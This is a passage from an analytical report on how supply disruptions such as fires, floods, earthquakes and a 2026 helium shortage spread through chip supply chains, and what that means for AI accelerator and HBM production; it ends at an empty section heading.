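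Memory was also getting scarce before the explosion. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) reported a shortage and rising prices on 28 June. The explosion then frightened buyers who already faced a shortage, and speculators joined them. Orders for chips in general hardly changed. In the United States, the ratio of new orders to shipments went from 1.11 in June to 1.12 in July and 1.07 in August. The ratio is a three-month average covering all chips, so it could hide a rush for memory, but it rules out a rush for chips in general.

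Sumitomo resumed production within about four months, and the American chip industry association announced that a resin shortage had been averted. A memory dealer later recalled that the accident had little effect on prices after several weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kobe Quake Artificially Jolted Prices for Memory Chips, Analysts Speculate*.

The case is a reasonable guide to what might happen if an obscure material for accelerators ran short, but a poor guide to the loss of a fab, because chipmakers could store months of resin and several other companies knew how to make it.

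### The Albuquerque fire, 2000

On the evening of 17 March 2000, lightning struck a power line in New Mexico, and the resulting power fluctuations started a fire at a Philips chip plant (fab) in Albuquerque. *The Spider's Strategy* (Mukherjee, 2008) reports that staff put it out within ten minutes. Smoke and soot did most of the damage, contaminating millions of chips and halting production for months. Fabs are vulnerable to small fires because even slight impurities can ruin chips. Munich Re's *Catastrophic error* describes a fab fire that reached only small parts of two clean rooms but exposed the more than 1,400 machines in them to smoke, soot and corrosion.

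The fab made radio chips for mobile phones, and its two largest customers were Nokia and Ericsson. Philips told both that production would return to normal within days. Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, a company history, says that Nokia nevertheless began redesigning its circuit boards at once to depend less on Philips. Nokia's managers also went to Philips' head office in Amsterdam to demand extra resources. According to *Ericsson versus Nokia* (2008), Nokia reserved spare capacity at other Philips plants and at every other supplier it could find, and changed some phones to accept Japanese and American chips.

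Ericsson had chosen a single source a few years earlier to simplify its supply chain. It waited after the plant failed, and by the time it understood how bad the damage was, Nokia had taken the spare capacity. Ericsson increased its own production of the chips in Sweden, but not by enough.

Ericsson is usually said to have lost $400 million in sales. Ericsson's own history gives a shortfall of 7 million phones, and its president, Kurt Hellström, told CNNMoney (2000) that the company could have sold 7 to 8 million more. These figures don't fit together well, because $400 million spread over 7 million phones is about $57 a phone, which is very cheap for the time. The $400 million may be lost profit or only part of the lost sales.

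Many accounts also blame the fire for Ericsson's exit from making phones on its own. Its phone division lost 24 billion kronor in 2000, half of it in restructuring costs. Even if the full $400 million, about 4 billion kronor at that October's exchange rate, was lost profit, the fire explains only about a third of the losses that didn't come from restructuring. The division was already in trouble when the fire happened. Ericsson told investors in July that customers had been switching from expensive phones to basic ones since late 1999, CNNMoney reported, and its board wanted better battery life and design.

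The account of Nokia's success is also uncertain. Its sales rose 54% that year, but demand for phones was booming anyway. In HR Exchange Network's *Helping Companies Stay Relevant*, Mukherjee, who spoke to Nokia executives, rejects the popular story of brilliant crisis management. It is better supported that two of the plant's customers had very different years, and that one of them, Nokia, acted while Philips was still promising a quick restart.

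Ericsson then built an elaborate system for tracking its suppliers' risks, but struggled to keep people interested. Norrman and Wieland (2020), in *The development of supply chain risk management over time*, found from interviews that the habits formed after the fire slowly faded between 2002 and 2007, when few accidents happened and key staff retired, until new shocks revived them. Recalling the financial crisis, one manager said that a fab takes 15 minutes to close and two years to return to full production.

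A buyer of accelerators would find it harder to do what Nokia did, because rival chip designers also depend on TSMC and there is little spare packaging capacity or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reserve. The AI company that reacted fastest could still get more than its rivals, mostly by taking supply that would otherwise have gone to them.

### The Thai floods, 2011

Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard-disk drives in 2011, when monsoon floods killed hundreds of people across the country. Between 15 and 21 October, the floods entered three industrial parks near Bangkok that contained all the Thai factories of Western Digital and Toshiba, according to mrb's *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*. The two competitors stopped production there at the same time because they had built in the same places. A computer maker that bought from both to protect itself would have lost part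 of its supply from each.

The research firm Gartner first expected the industry to ship at least 10 million fewer drives than planned in the fourth quarter. Shipments fell by 52 million, or 30%, from the previous quarter, to 123.3 million, TWICE reported. Western Digital's fell by 51%, to 28.5 million. Seagate's factories stayed dry, but it had trouble getting components. Evertiq's *Thailand Flooding helps Seagate move into first place* reports that its shipments fell by 8%, to 46.9 million. Because this was a smaller fall than the industry's, Seagate's market share rose from 29% to 38%.

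Drive prices rose 28% on average, from $51 to $66, according to Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012). Some retail prices rose much more. Industry revenue, roughly estimated as shipments times average price, fell from $8.9 billion before the floods to $8.1 billion after them, so buyers paid only 9% less for 30% fewer drives. If Seagate's prices followed the average, its revenue rose by about a fifth. Even Western Digital recovered part of its loss, because its average price was 47% higher than a year earlier.

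The shortage also hurt companies whose own products were plentiful. TWICE reported that computer makers without enough drives bought fewer processors, and that Intel warned investors about the drop. A shortage of HBM could similarly leave finished AI processors in storage, though TSMC and its customers would probably cut back wafer production once they expected it.

Western Digital restarted one building on 30 November, 46 days after the water came in, though the building had been under six feet of water, according to StorageReview's *Western Digital Offers Update on Thailand Factory Recovery Efforts and Market Effects*. The company did not expect to reach its old output until September 2012. The research firm IHS expected the whole industry to recover in the third quarter of that year, but did not expect prices to return to their old level until 2014.

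Drives may have stayed expensive partly because the industry was becoming more concentrated. Seagate was buying Samsung's drive business and Western Digital was buying Hitachi's, which would leave fewer companies competing on price. The floods alone therefore can't explain how long prices stayed high. They also can't show how quickly the supply of accelerators would recover, because three-quarters of drive production was outside Thailand, while advanced packaging is far more concentrated.

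### The Wuxi memory fire, 2013

On 4 September 2013, a fire broke out at the Wuxi, China, plant of SK Hynix, now the largest or second-largest maker of HBM. The plant made half of the company's DRAM, and the company had about 30% of the world market, according to Wang (2013), in *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*. Wuxi therefore made about 15% of the world's DRAM. Wu (2013), in *SK Hynix's Two-Month Lack of Output to Amount to 260K Capacity Decrease*, reported that the fire damaged capacity for about 100,000 of the plant's 130,000 wafers a month and that smoke affected the rest.

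Accounts of the outage differ. SK Hynix announced a partial restart after three days, but in early October Wu still expected no output in September or October. Kuo (2013), in *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January*, later reported that production had stopped for a month, cutting world DRAM supply by 10% in one month. The lag between restarting machines and finishing chips may explain part of the difference. Kuo forecast that full recovery would take more than four months.

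The spot price of a common memory chip rose by about 20% the day after the fire, to a three-year high of $1.90, according to Quartz's *How a little-noticed factory fire disrupted the global electronics supply*. The chips on sale that day had been made before the fire, so buyers were paying for an expected shortage. They were about right this time, as prices by December were nearly 20% higher than before the fire, although analysts had forecast a fall in the second half of 2013.

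SK Hynix quickly increased capacity elsewhere to keep its customers, but some still couldn't get enough chips. Digitimes reported that computer makers were turning to other suppliers in December to maintain their safety stocks. Wu expected Micron to overtake SK Hynix as the second-largest DRAM maker in the fourth quarter.

The Wuxi fire is the closest of these cases to an accelerator shortage, since accelerators use HBM, which is a kind of DRAM. The loss could be much larger today. A fire that stopped half of SK Hynix's HBM production would remove about a quarter of world HBM supply by revenue, when memory is already scarce. HBM buyers would also have to wait for replacement chips to be qualified, whereas computer makers in 2013 could switch to similar chips fairly easily.

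### Panic buying and spare capacity

| Case | Supply lost | Recovery | Price rise | Main losers | Main gainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo, 1993 | About half of resin, very little memory | Restart within about 4 months | Spot memory roughly doubled | Small computer makers | Sellers with memory in stock |
| Philips, 2000 | Unknown | Months | Unknown | Ericsson | Nokia |
| Thailand, 2011 | 30% of disk drives in one quarter | About 11 months (forecast) | 28% on average | Western Digital, computer makers | Seagate |
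| SK Hynix, 2013 | 10% of DRAM in one month | Over 4 months (forecast) | Nearly 20% | SK Hynix, computer makers | Micron (forecast) |

The accident that removed the least memory caused the largest price jump. Spot prices exaggerate the difference because many large buyers don't pay them, but a sudden price rise is still a poor measure of how much supply was lost.

Panic buying can turn a small loss into a large shortage. Suppose buyers normally hold four weeks of stock and decide to build it up to six over the next four weeks. They have to order six weeks' worth of parts in that time, so orders rise by 50% even though nobody is using more. The Wuxi fire, by comparison, removed 10% of supply for a month. Rising prices make the shortage look real and bring in more buyers. Once buyers have built up their stock, orders fall back to normal or below, which would explain why memory prices settled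 in 1993 without any new source of resin.

Each buyer still has good reason to hurry. If a lost plant supplied two companies equally and other plants can replace half its output, the first company to ask may replace all of its lost supply and leave none for the other, even though the average shortage is 50%. Ericsson lost out partly in this way, and so could an AI company that waited for a supplier's damage report.

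Hoarding accelerators would cost far more than hoarding resin, and newer chips would soon make the hoard less valuable. AI companies would be more likely to order early, or to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel some later. A chipmaker would then struggle to tell how much its customers really needed, and could build too much capacity or too little.

Rival suppliers gain most easily when customers can switch to them. Samsung has already benefited from SK Hynix's delay in qualifying HBM4. But a rival can gain without supplying more. Seagate probably earned more after the floods while shipping fewer drives, and a memory maker that was already sold out could also earn more by raising its prices.

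## How far does one supplier's failure usually spread?

When economists followed thousands of companies through natural disasters, they found that a typical customer of a stricken supplier lost a few percentage points of sales growth compared with companies whose suppliers were not hit. The loss was larger when the customer could not easily replace the input. Carmakers lost far more in the famous supply failures, but those are a biased sample. Studying thousands of companies reduces this bias, because people write about the fires that stopped Toyota or Ericsson and not about the many that no customer noticed.

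### Losses among customers, and among their customers

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and did over $1 billion of damage. They knew who supplied whom because US rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They counted a supplier as hit if the disaster struck the county of its headquarters. They left out pairs of companies headquartered within 300 miles of each other, since the same disaster might have damaged both.

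Sales growth at the affected suppliers fell by roughly 3 to 4.5 percentage points over the next three quarters. Their customers' sales growth later fell by 2 to 3 points, about a quarter of the average growth rate of 10%. That is a large drop given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold. The customers did not make up the lost sales, and their share prices fell by about 1%.

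Nearly all of this damage came from inputs that were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat called a supplier "specific" if it made differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. By the first measure, a disaster at a specific supplier cut customers' growth by 4.3 to 5 points, while a disaster at any other supplier cut it by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. By the other two measures, the drop was 3.2 to 3.9 points for specific suppliers and 1.1 to 2 points for others. Makers of accelerators and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably count as specific by all three measures.

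Growth at the customers' other suppliers also fell, by 3.8 percentage points, although no disaster had hit them, because a company that lacks one part buys less of the others. Intel had this problem when the Thai floods left computer makers short of disk drives. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, SK Hynix and Samsung would have nowhere to send much of their HBM.

For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost about $2.40. The customers were much bigger companies, so a smaller percentage loss came to more money. Multiplying TSMC's revenue by 2.4 therefore wouldn't predict the cost of losing it. Most of the affected suppliers also kept delivering, so the fall of 2 to 3 points is the average effect of a fairly mild disruption. A complete stop at an irreplaceable supplier would do much more harm.

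The American data were poorly suited to following a shock further along the chain. Barrot and Sauvagnat looked for an effect on customers' customers in a second, broader dataset and found a small, statistically insignificant fall. In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2020), Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues used better data, a credit agency's records of about 750,000 Japanese firms, to trace the effects of the March 2011 earthquake. They grouped firms outside the four worst-hit prefectures by the number of supply links between them and the disaster area, and compared each group with firms at least five links away.

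Direct customers of firms in the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points less than the comparison group in the following year. Those customers' own customers grew 2.8 points less, and firms four links away still grew 2.1 points less. Suppliers to firms in the disaster area were also affected, growing 3.1 points less at one link and 1 point less at four. The pattern held in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power cuts. It disappeared when the economists replaced the real supply links with random ones. Among companies with a single plant, direct customers grew 2.3 points less, so some of the 3.8-point figure may reflect damage to customers' own plants.

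Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points less than other Japanese firms. Their true loss was probably larger, because the earthquake had indirectly hurt many of those other firms too. The figure for their customers is larger but uses a different comparison group, so it doesn't show that the customers did worse.

The national loss was also larger than the region's size would suggest. The four prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output and their growth fell by 2.2 points, which by itself would lower national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a total effect of 0.47 points, and only 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan. The region was not especially important to manufacturing. The same model gives a loss of up to 2.17 points for a severe earthquake in Tokai, a hub of Japanese industry.

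Monthly data show that companies could do little at first to replace missing parts. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which got about 22% of their inputs by cost from Japan. After the 2011 earthquake there, the subsidiaries' imports of parts and their output fell together by about the same percentage, so they had apparently replaced almost none of what they lost. The economists had no monthly production figures, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy for output. Imports reached their lowest point in June and returned to trend only in October.

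The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, no amount of one can make up for a lack of the other. For American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the subsidiary's labour and equipment. For other American companies that used Japanese inputs, the elasticity between Japanese and other materials was 0.42 to 0.62. The subsidiaries may be less able than most companies to switch inputs because they buy mostly from their own corporate group, and Boehm and colleagues advise care in applying the results elsewhere.

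Carvalho and colleagues found much more substitution between inputs, with an elasticity somewhat above one. However, they used annual sales, which can hide shorter shortages. A factory that cannot replace a part in May may have found another source by the following March. Accelerators would probably take longer to replace than most Japanese parts did, because a rival cannot build a fab in a year.

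### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive product

When the elasticity is zero, a factory uses its inputs in fixed proportions. If it has quantities *A* and *B* of two inputs, and each unit of the product needs *a* of the first and *b* of the second, then

output = min(*A*/*a*, *B*/*b*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose an accelerator needs one processor and eight stacks of HBM, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 8. With 100,000 processors and 800,000 stacks, a company can finish 100,000 accelerators. If the memory makers deliver only 600,000 stacks, it can finish 75,000, and the other 25,000 processors sit in storage. Buying more processors would not help.

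A shortage of a one-dollar part would reduce accelerator output as much as a shortage of expensive HBM. If each $25,000 accelerator needs one such part, a shortfall of 25,000 parts costs the part's maker $25,000 in sales and the accelerator's seller $625 million. The seller would gladly pay a thousand times the normal price for the part, but can't buy it if the only factory that makes it has burned down.

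Fixed proportions are an approximation, because a designer could eventually sell a version of the accelerator with fewer memory stacks. The formula also describes only the output of new accelerators, and those already installed keep working.

Economists often use a simple rule, Hulten's theorem, to judge how much a supplier matters to the whole economy. If a supplier's sales equal a fraction *λ* of GDP, a 1% fall in its productivity lowers total output by *λ*%, whatever the supplier makes. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) remark in a set of slides that the rule treats shocks to Walmart and to electricity as equally important.

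The rule works for small shocks in an efficient economy, where an input's price reflects what a little more of it is worth to buyers, and companies can shift some workers and equipment into making it. In a severe shortage, they can't do this fast enough, so the price soars. The supplier's share of spending, *λ*, rises as its output falls, and each further loss does more harm than the one before. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the rule to include such effects, which almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the 1970s oil shocks.

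The error can be far larger for a cheap part. A one-dollar part makes up 0.004% of the price of a $25,000 accelerator, so if we estimate the effect from its share of spending, losing half the supply would reduce accelerator output by about 0.002%. But if each accelerator needs a fixed number of these parts, output would fall by half.

### When every supplier becomes slightly less reliable

A supply network can also fail without any single disaster. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models a network in which each company needs *m* different custom-made inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and may fail because of a strike, a late delivery or a misunderstood order. The suppliers need inputs of their own, and so on for *d* steps, until the inputs are ordinary goods that anyone can buy.

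Let *r*(*d*) be the probability that a company with *d* steps behind it can produce. A given supplier is useful only if it can produce and the link to it works, which has probability *x* · *r*(*d* − 1). The company can get an input if at least one of its *n* suppliers is useful, and it must get all *m* inputs, so

*r*(*d*) = [1 − (1 − *x* · *r*(*d* − 1))^*n*]^*m*, with *r*(0) = 1.

In a model by Elliott and colleagues, each company needs two inputs, has two possible suppliers for each, and depends on a very long supply chain. If each link between a company and a supplier works 85% of the time, about 86% of companies can produce. If links work 84% of the time, none can. The researchers call this drop a precipice. When links are barely reliable enough to avoid it, a slight deterioration across all of them, caused by weaker courts or tighter credit for example, can stop production everywhere.

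Companies can pay to make their links more reliable, but much of the benefit goes to firms further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues show that companies may therefore leave the whole network at a point where a small shock could make production collapse. This happens over a range of costs and profits, so it needn't be a rare coincidence. A planner who counted everyone's benefits would always pay for more reliability. When one product becomes fragile, so do all the products that depend on it.

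I would not read the precipice straight onto AI chips.

The supply chain for accelerators has far fewer steps than a collapse requires in the model. After five steps, 90% of companies can still produce if links work 85% of the time, and 87% can if links work 84% of the time. In a chain this short, the number of suppliers matters much more than a small drop in reliability. If links work 99% of the time, only 54% of companies can produce after five steps when every input has a single source, but more than 99.9% can when every input has two.

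Those figures assume that suppliers fail independently, but Nvidia and AMD would fail together if TSMC stopped production. The model also consists of many small firms, none of which matters much alone, so it cannot describe the loss of a company like TSMC. It is better suited to changes that make thousands of specialised suppliers slightly less reliable at once, such as stricter export licensing or slower shipping.

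### What Ford found in its own supply chain

Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, worked with Ford for three years on identifying which suppliers could stop its production. Their model takes a supplier's site out of action for the time it would need to recover, whatever the cause, and calculates the effect on Ford. This avoids the usual first step of estimating how likely each disaster is, which is nearly impossible for rare events. Managers need to consider probabilities only for the sites where the damage would be serious.

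Ford also compared each site's time to recover with the time Ford could survive without it. For example, if an engine plant needs 8 weeks to recover and Ford has 10 weeks of cover, Ford would lose no output. If the maker of a cheap seal needs 12 weeks and Ford has 2 weeks of cover, Ford would lose 10 weeks' production of every car that uses the seal. Ford's greatest exposures often lay with makers of low-cost parts, which managers tended to overlook while watching the strategic suppliers they spent the most on. *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* (Harvard Business Review, 2015) reports that Ford went on to use the method to track its exposure daily or weekly.

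Gilmore, a columnist for the trade publication Supply Chain Digest, calls a chain very robust if the time to survive exceeds the time to recover at every point, but notes that the method gives little guidance on how much to spend. Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains* that the original version also treats recovery times as known and lets only one site fail at a time. Recovery can take much longer than expected, as when Philips promised Nokia and Ericsson a restart within days but needed months. Several sites can also fail at once; an earthquake in Taiwan, for example, could stop both wafer production and packaging.

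### Which conditions hold for accelerators?

These studies and the earlier cases suggest that a supplier's failure spreads widely under four conditions. Accelerators clearly meet two of them and partly meet the other two. Holding stock may only delay losses, since Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when suppliers held larger stocks, their customers still had losses, but about one quarter later.

| Condition | Evidence that it matters | Does it hold for accelerators? |
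|---|---|---|
| Specific input | Customers lost 4.3–5 points of growth, against 0.2 for replaceable goods (Barrot and Sauvagnat) | Yes. Engineers fit each chip to one foundry's process |
| Thin stock | Toyota had two days of valves and stopped almost at once | Partly. Chips in production cover two to four months |
| Slow qualification | Carmakers needed months to approve new chips in 2025 | Yes. HBM takes months of testing |
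| No spare capacity | Nokia reserved the spare capacity in 2000 and Ericsson went short | Yes for HBM and packaging, partly for wafers |

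## How has the AI chip supply chain coped with shocks so far?

Accelerators meet most of the conditions under which a supplier's failure spreads widely, but shocks to their supply chain have so far reduced output only slightly. Earthquakes have stopped TSMC's fabs several times since 1999, and the fabs were working again within days. In March 2026 a war cut off nearly a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers can't do without, but the loss had no measurable effect on chip sales or production in its first ten weeks. Some observers had predicted months of lost production each time.

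### Earthquakes in Taiwan

On 21 September 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck central Taiwan. The science park at Hsinchu then had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's, according to Semiconductor Digest. TSMC (1999) announced that day that its buildings and its water and air systems had survived, and that standby power had let staff shut the machines down in an orderly way. But the earthquake had ruined a substation in central Taiwan, so competing companies with intact fabs lost power at the same time. TSMC received only a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth. Its wafer production was at 20% by the fifth day and reached 90% on the eighth.

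UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, needed 11 days to recover, and one of its executives told the Taipei Times (1999) that the power cut had prolonged the recovery. UMC (1999) estimated that it would lose 25% of its September revenue and 12.5% of its October revenue. Together, these losses equal about 11 days' revenue, so the company seems to have lost roughly what it would have earned during the recovery.

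Tech Monitor reported that most of Taiwan's chip fabs were running four days after the earthquake and that the industry was back to full production within ten. A front-page story in a major American newspaper had predicted that recovery might take six months. The spot price of memory passed $20 two days after the earthquake and later fell to $10. Computer and phone makers ran short of some Taiwanese components, typically by 5% to 10%, but those parts had already been scarce in July and August.

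The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024 was about as strong, but this time TSMC's fabs kept their power. GPB's *Taiwan earthquake briefly halts chip factories that power the global economy* places its centre off the east coast, about 90 miles from the fabs. More than 70% of the company's machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The EUV scanners were undamaged. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) puts the cost at about $92 million after insurance, mostly for scrapped wafers and materials.

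Restarting a fab's machines doesn't recover the wafers that were ruined inside them. If a fab starts *w* wafers a day and each takes *c* days to finish, about *w* × *c* wafers are in process at any time. A fab that scraps a fraction *q* of them loses *q* × *c* days of output. If each wafer takes 100 days, scrapping 5% of the wafers in process loses as much output as a five-day halt, even if the fab restarts within hours.

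A fab can make up for such losses only if it has spare capacity. A fab that normally uses a fraction *u* of its capacity needs

*D* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

days at full speed to make up for *D* lost days. At 80% use, three lost days take 12 days to recover. At 98% they take 147. Evertiq's *Earthquake update* reports that Taiwan's fabs for older processes were running at 50–80% of capacity in April 2024, so they recovered their losses quickly. The makers of AI chips now have much less slack, and the same earthquake would probably cost them more.

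An earthquake on 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more. It was centred in the south of the island, much closer to the company's fabs in Tainan. One of those, Fab 18, specialises in the 3- and 5-nanometre processes used for AI processors, so the earthquake tested the production of these chips more directly than any other shock so far. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025), Fab 18 was fully operational two days later, while the recovery of Fab 14, an older plant, was still uncertain.

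Estimates of how many wafers were damaged differ widely. Taiwanese press reports, citing supply-chain sources, put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 at Fab 18 and over 30,000 at Fab 14. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites a total of up to 20,000. TSMC said only that it had scrapped "a certain number".

The financial loss is better known. TSMC (2025) estimated it at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or 1.8% of its revenue that month. The company expected quarterly revenue near the bottom of its forecast range, about 1.6% below the midpoint, and left its outlook for the year unchanged. AI companies hardly noticed the loss, but TrendForce thought that most advanced wafers were going into inventory at the time, and customers waiting for every chip would have felt it more.

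### The Kumamoto earthquake, July 2026

On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto, a centre of chipmaking in southern Japan. TSMC evacuated its fab there and confirmed the same day that the building was safe. Checking the machines took several more days, according to 김 (2026) in *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개*. Six days after the earthquake, TSMC announced that production was back to normal. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) had already predicted that the earthquake would have little effect on the company's revenue.

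This recovery is only weak evidence of how accelerator production would cope with a shock. TSMC built the Kumamoto fab for 12- to 28-nanometre processes, which suit image sensors and cars, and Sony and the car-parts maker Denso own small stakes in it. AI processors are made on 3- to 5-nanometre lines, and the fab isn't one of TSMC's CoWoS packaging plants either. A closure lasting months would have hurt carmakers and camera makers long before it hurt AI companies.

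Kumamoto's equipment factories are more relevant to AI chip supply. Tokyo Electron has two plants there that make machines to coat wafers with light-sensitive film, clean them and stack chips in three dimensions. It stopped both for inspections, which raised fears of late deliveries to fabs elsewhere, according to News On Japan's *Will Kumamoto Quake Drive Overseas Chipmakers Away?* It found no serious damage and planned to restart from 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026). Sony's image-sensor plant was slower, beginning a staged restart on 4 August and expecting to reach its pre-quake output by the middle of the month, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026).

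| Earthquake | Strongest shaking at TSMC's fabs | TSMC's recovery | TSMC's reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, September 1999 | Unknown | 90% of output on day 8 | Unknown |
| Taiwan, April 2024 | Level 5 | All machines within 3 days | NT$3 billion |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Level 5 | 2 days at Fab 18 | NT$5.3 billion |
| Kumamoto, July 2026 | Upper level 5 | 6 days | Unknown |

The levels measure shaking at a particular place, on scales that end at 7 in both Taiwan and Japan. In the three recent earthquakes, shaking at TSMC's fabs did not exceed level 5, although it reached 7 elsewhere in Kumamoto. TSMC is better prepared than it was in 1999, when few foundries bolted their machines to the floor, and it builds its newer fabs to resist stronger shaking. Nobody knows how well a leading-edge fab would survive level 6 or 7. The much larger earthquake of 2011 closed the Renesas fab at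 Naka for nearly three months.

### The loss of Qatar's helium, 2026

Helium is a by-product of natural gas. Chipmakers blow it between the wafer and its holder to carry heat away during etching, and also use it to flush out toxic residue and cool EUV scanners. The physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could replace helium in some of these uses but might cost 10,000 times as much.

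Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025, at its Ras Laffan gas complex. Iranian drone strikes stopped production there on 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Two days later Qatar's state energy company declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that more strikes that month cut annual helium exports by 14% and did damage that would take years to repair. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Qatar's supply was still cut off in November.

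Early predictions about the helium shortage were alarming. Tom's Hardware described the chip supply chain as on a two-week clock. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Fitch that shortages lasting more than about six weeks could force chipmakers to reschedule production or reserve it for their most valuable products. "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore," the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026).

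South Korea looked especially vulnerable because it bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025 and makes most of the world's HBM. Taiwan's dependence is disputed. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cites a figure of about 30%, but Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that nearly 88% of the rare gases Taiwan's chipmakers imported in 2025 came from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier. That category includes other gases, so the share for helium may not be exactly 88%, but Fitch also thought that Taiwan got most of its helium from Qatar. The 30% figure is probably much too low.

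G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, predicted in March that the helium shortage would be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. He based this on nine earlier disasters, apparently including the resin explosion of 1993. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, Hutcheson (2026) calculated that chip sales averaged slightly above their long-run trend in the twelve months after those disasters.

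Hutcheson's prediction was right, but the historical argument for it is weak. Sales revenue can rise during a shortage because prices rise, as probably happened to Seagate after the Thai floods. Hutcheson also found that the number of chips sold was half a percent above trend, which partly answers this objection. But his trend is a centred five-year average that includes sales after the disaster, so a long slump would pull down the trend too. World totals could also hide a shortage among one company's customers if another's were well supplied.

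### Why the chip plants kept running

In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, Hutcheson still found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. That was too early to be conclusive, because chipmakers might have been using up their stocks. Helium is hard to store because it travels as a liquid near absolute zero, in containers that keep it cold for only a limited time. One former gas executive said that chipmakers could hold about a month and a half's supply. According to Korean press reports, however, Samsung and SK Hynix had about six months' stock, which may include helium that their suppliers were holding for them.

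The stocks only had to replace the missing Qatari gas. If South Korea's other sources kept delivering their usual 35.3%, a month and a half's stock would have lasted about ten weeks, until mid-May, and six months' stock about nine months, until early December. Hutcheson's assessment therefore came just as the smaller stock would have been running out.

The later evidence is more convincing. TSMC (2026) reported that its revenue from April to June was 12% higher than in the previous quarter. Chips take months to make, so many of those it sold had entered the fab before the war. But many stages of production need helium, so a serious shortage would have delayed wafers already in production. In November, eight months after Qatar's production stopped, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting its plants.

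*Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* reports in its headline that chip output was already suffering, but Cameron Johnson, a consultant it quotes, described what companies "might" do if the shortage continued. There is better evidence of pressure on smaller chipmakers. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

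Recycling helped the largest companies most. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. Raising recovery from 80% to 90% halves the amount of helium a fab has to buy. Samsung was at an earlier stage, with a recycling system on only some production lines. Extending it to all of them would have cut the company's total helium use by about 18.6%.

Chip plants also kept running partly because chipmakers could afford to outbid other helium users, such as hospitals and laboratories, and some of those users got less. Fitch put helium at 0.5–1% of a chipmaker's production costs. One forecast was for the price to rise from about $500 per thousand cubic feet to $2,000, which would add only 1.5–3% to those costs. The foundry GlobalFoundries expected its profit margin to fall by about half a percentage point each quarter, roughly the effect of a doubled helium price on a company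 at the lower end of Fitch's range.

Chipmakers increasingly bought their helium from the United States, the world's largest producer. Samsung and SK Hynix signed long-term supply agreements in the spring, TrendForce (2026) reported. By July, East Asia's three big chipmaking economies outside China were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

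Two weeks later, Wang noted in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) that this shift had replaced one dependence with another. Among other producers, Russia restricted helium exports in April and China, which makes only 1.6% of the world's supply, froze its exports in July, according to Zafar (2026) in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*. The United States finished selling its federal helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, and one official called it a potential "single point of failure", St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

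### The labour dispute at Samsung

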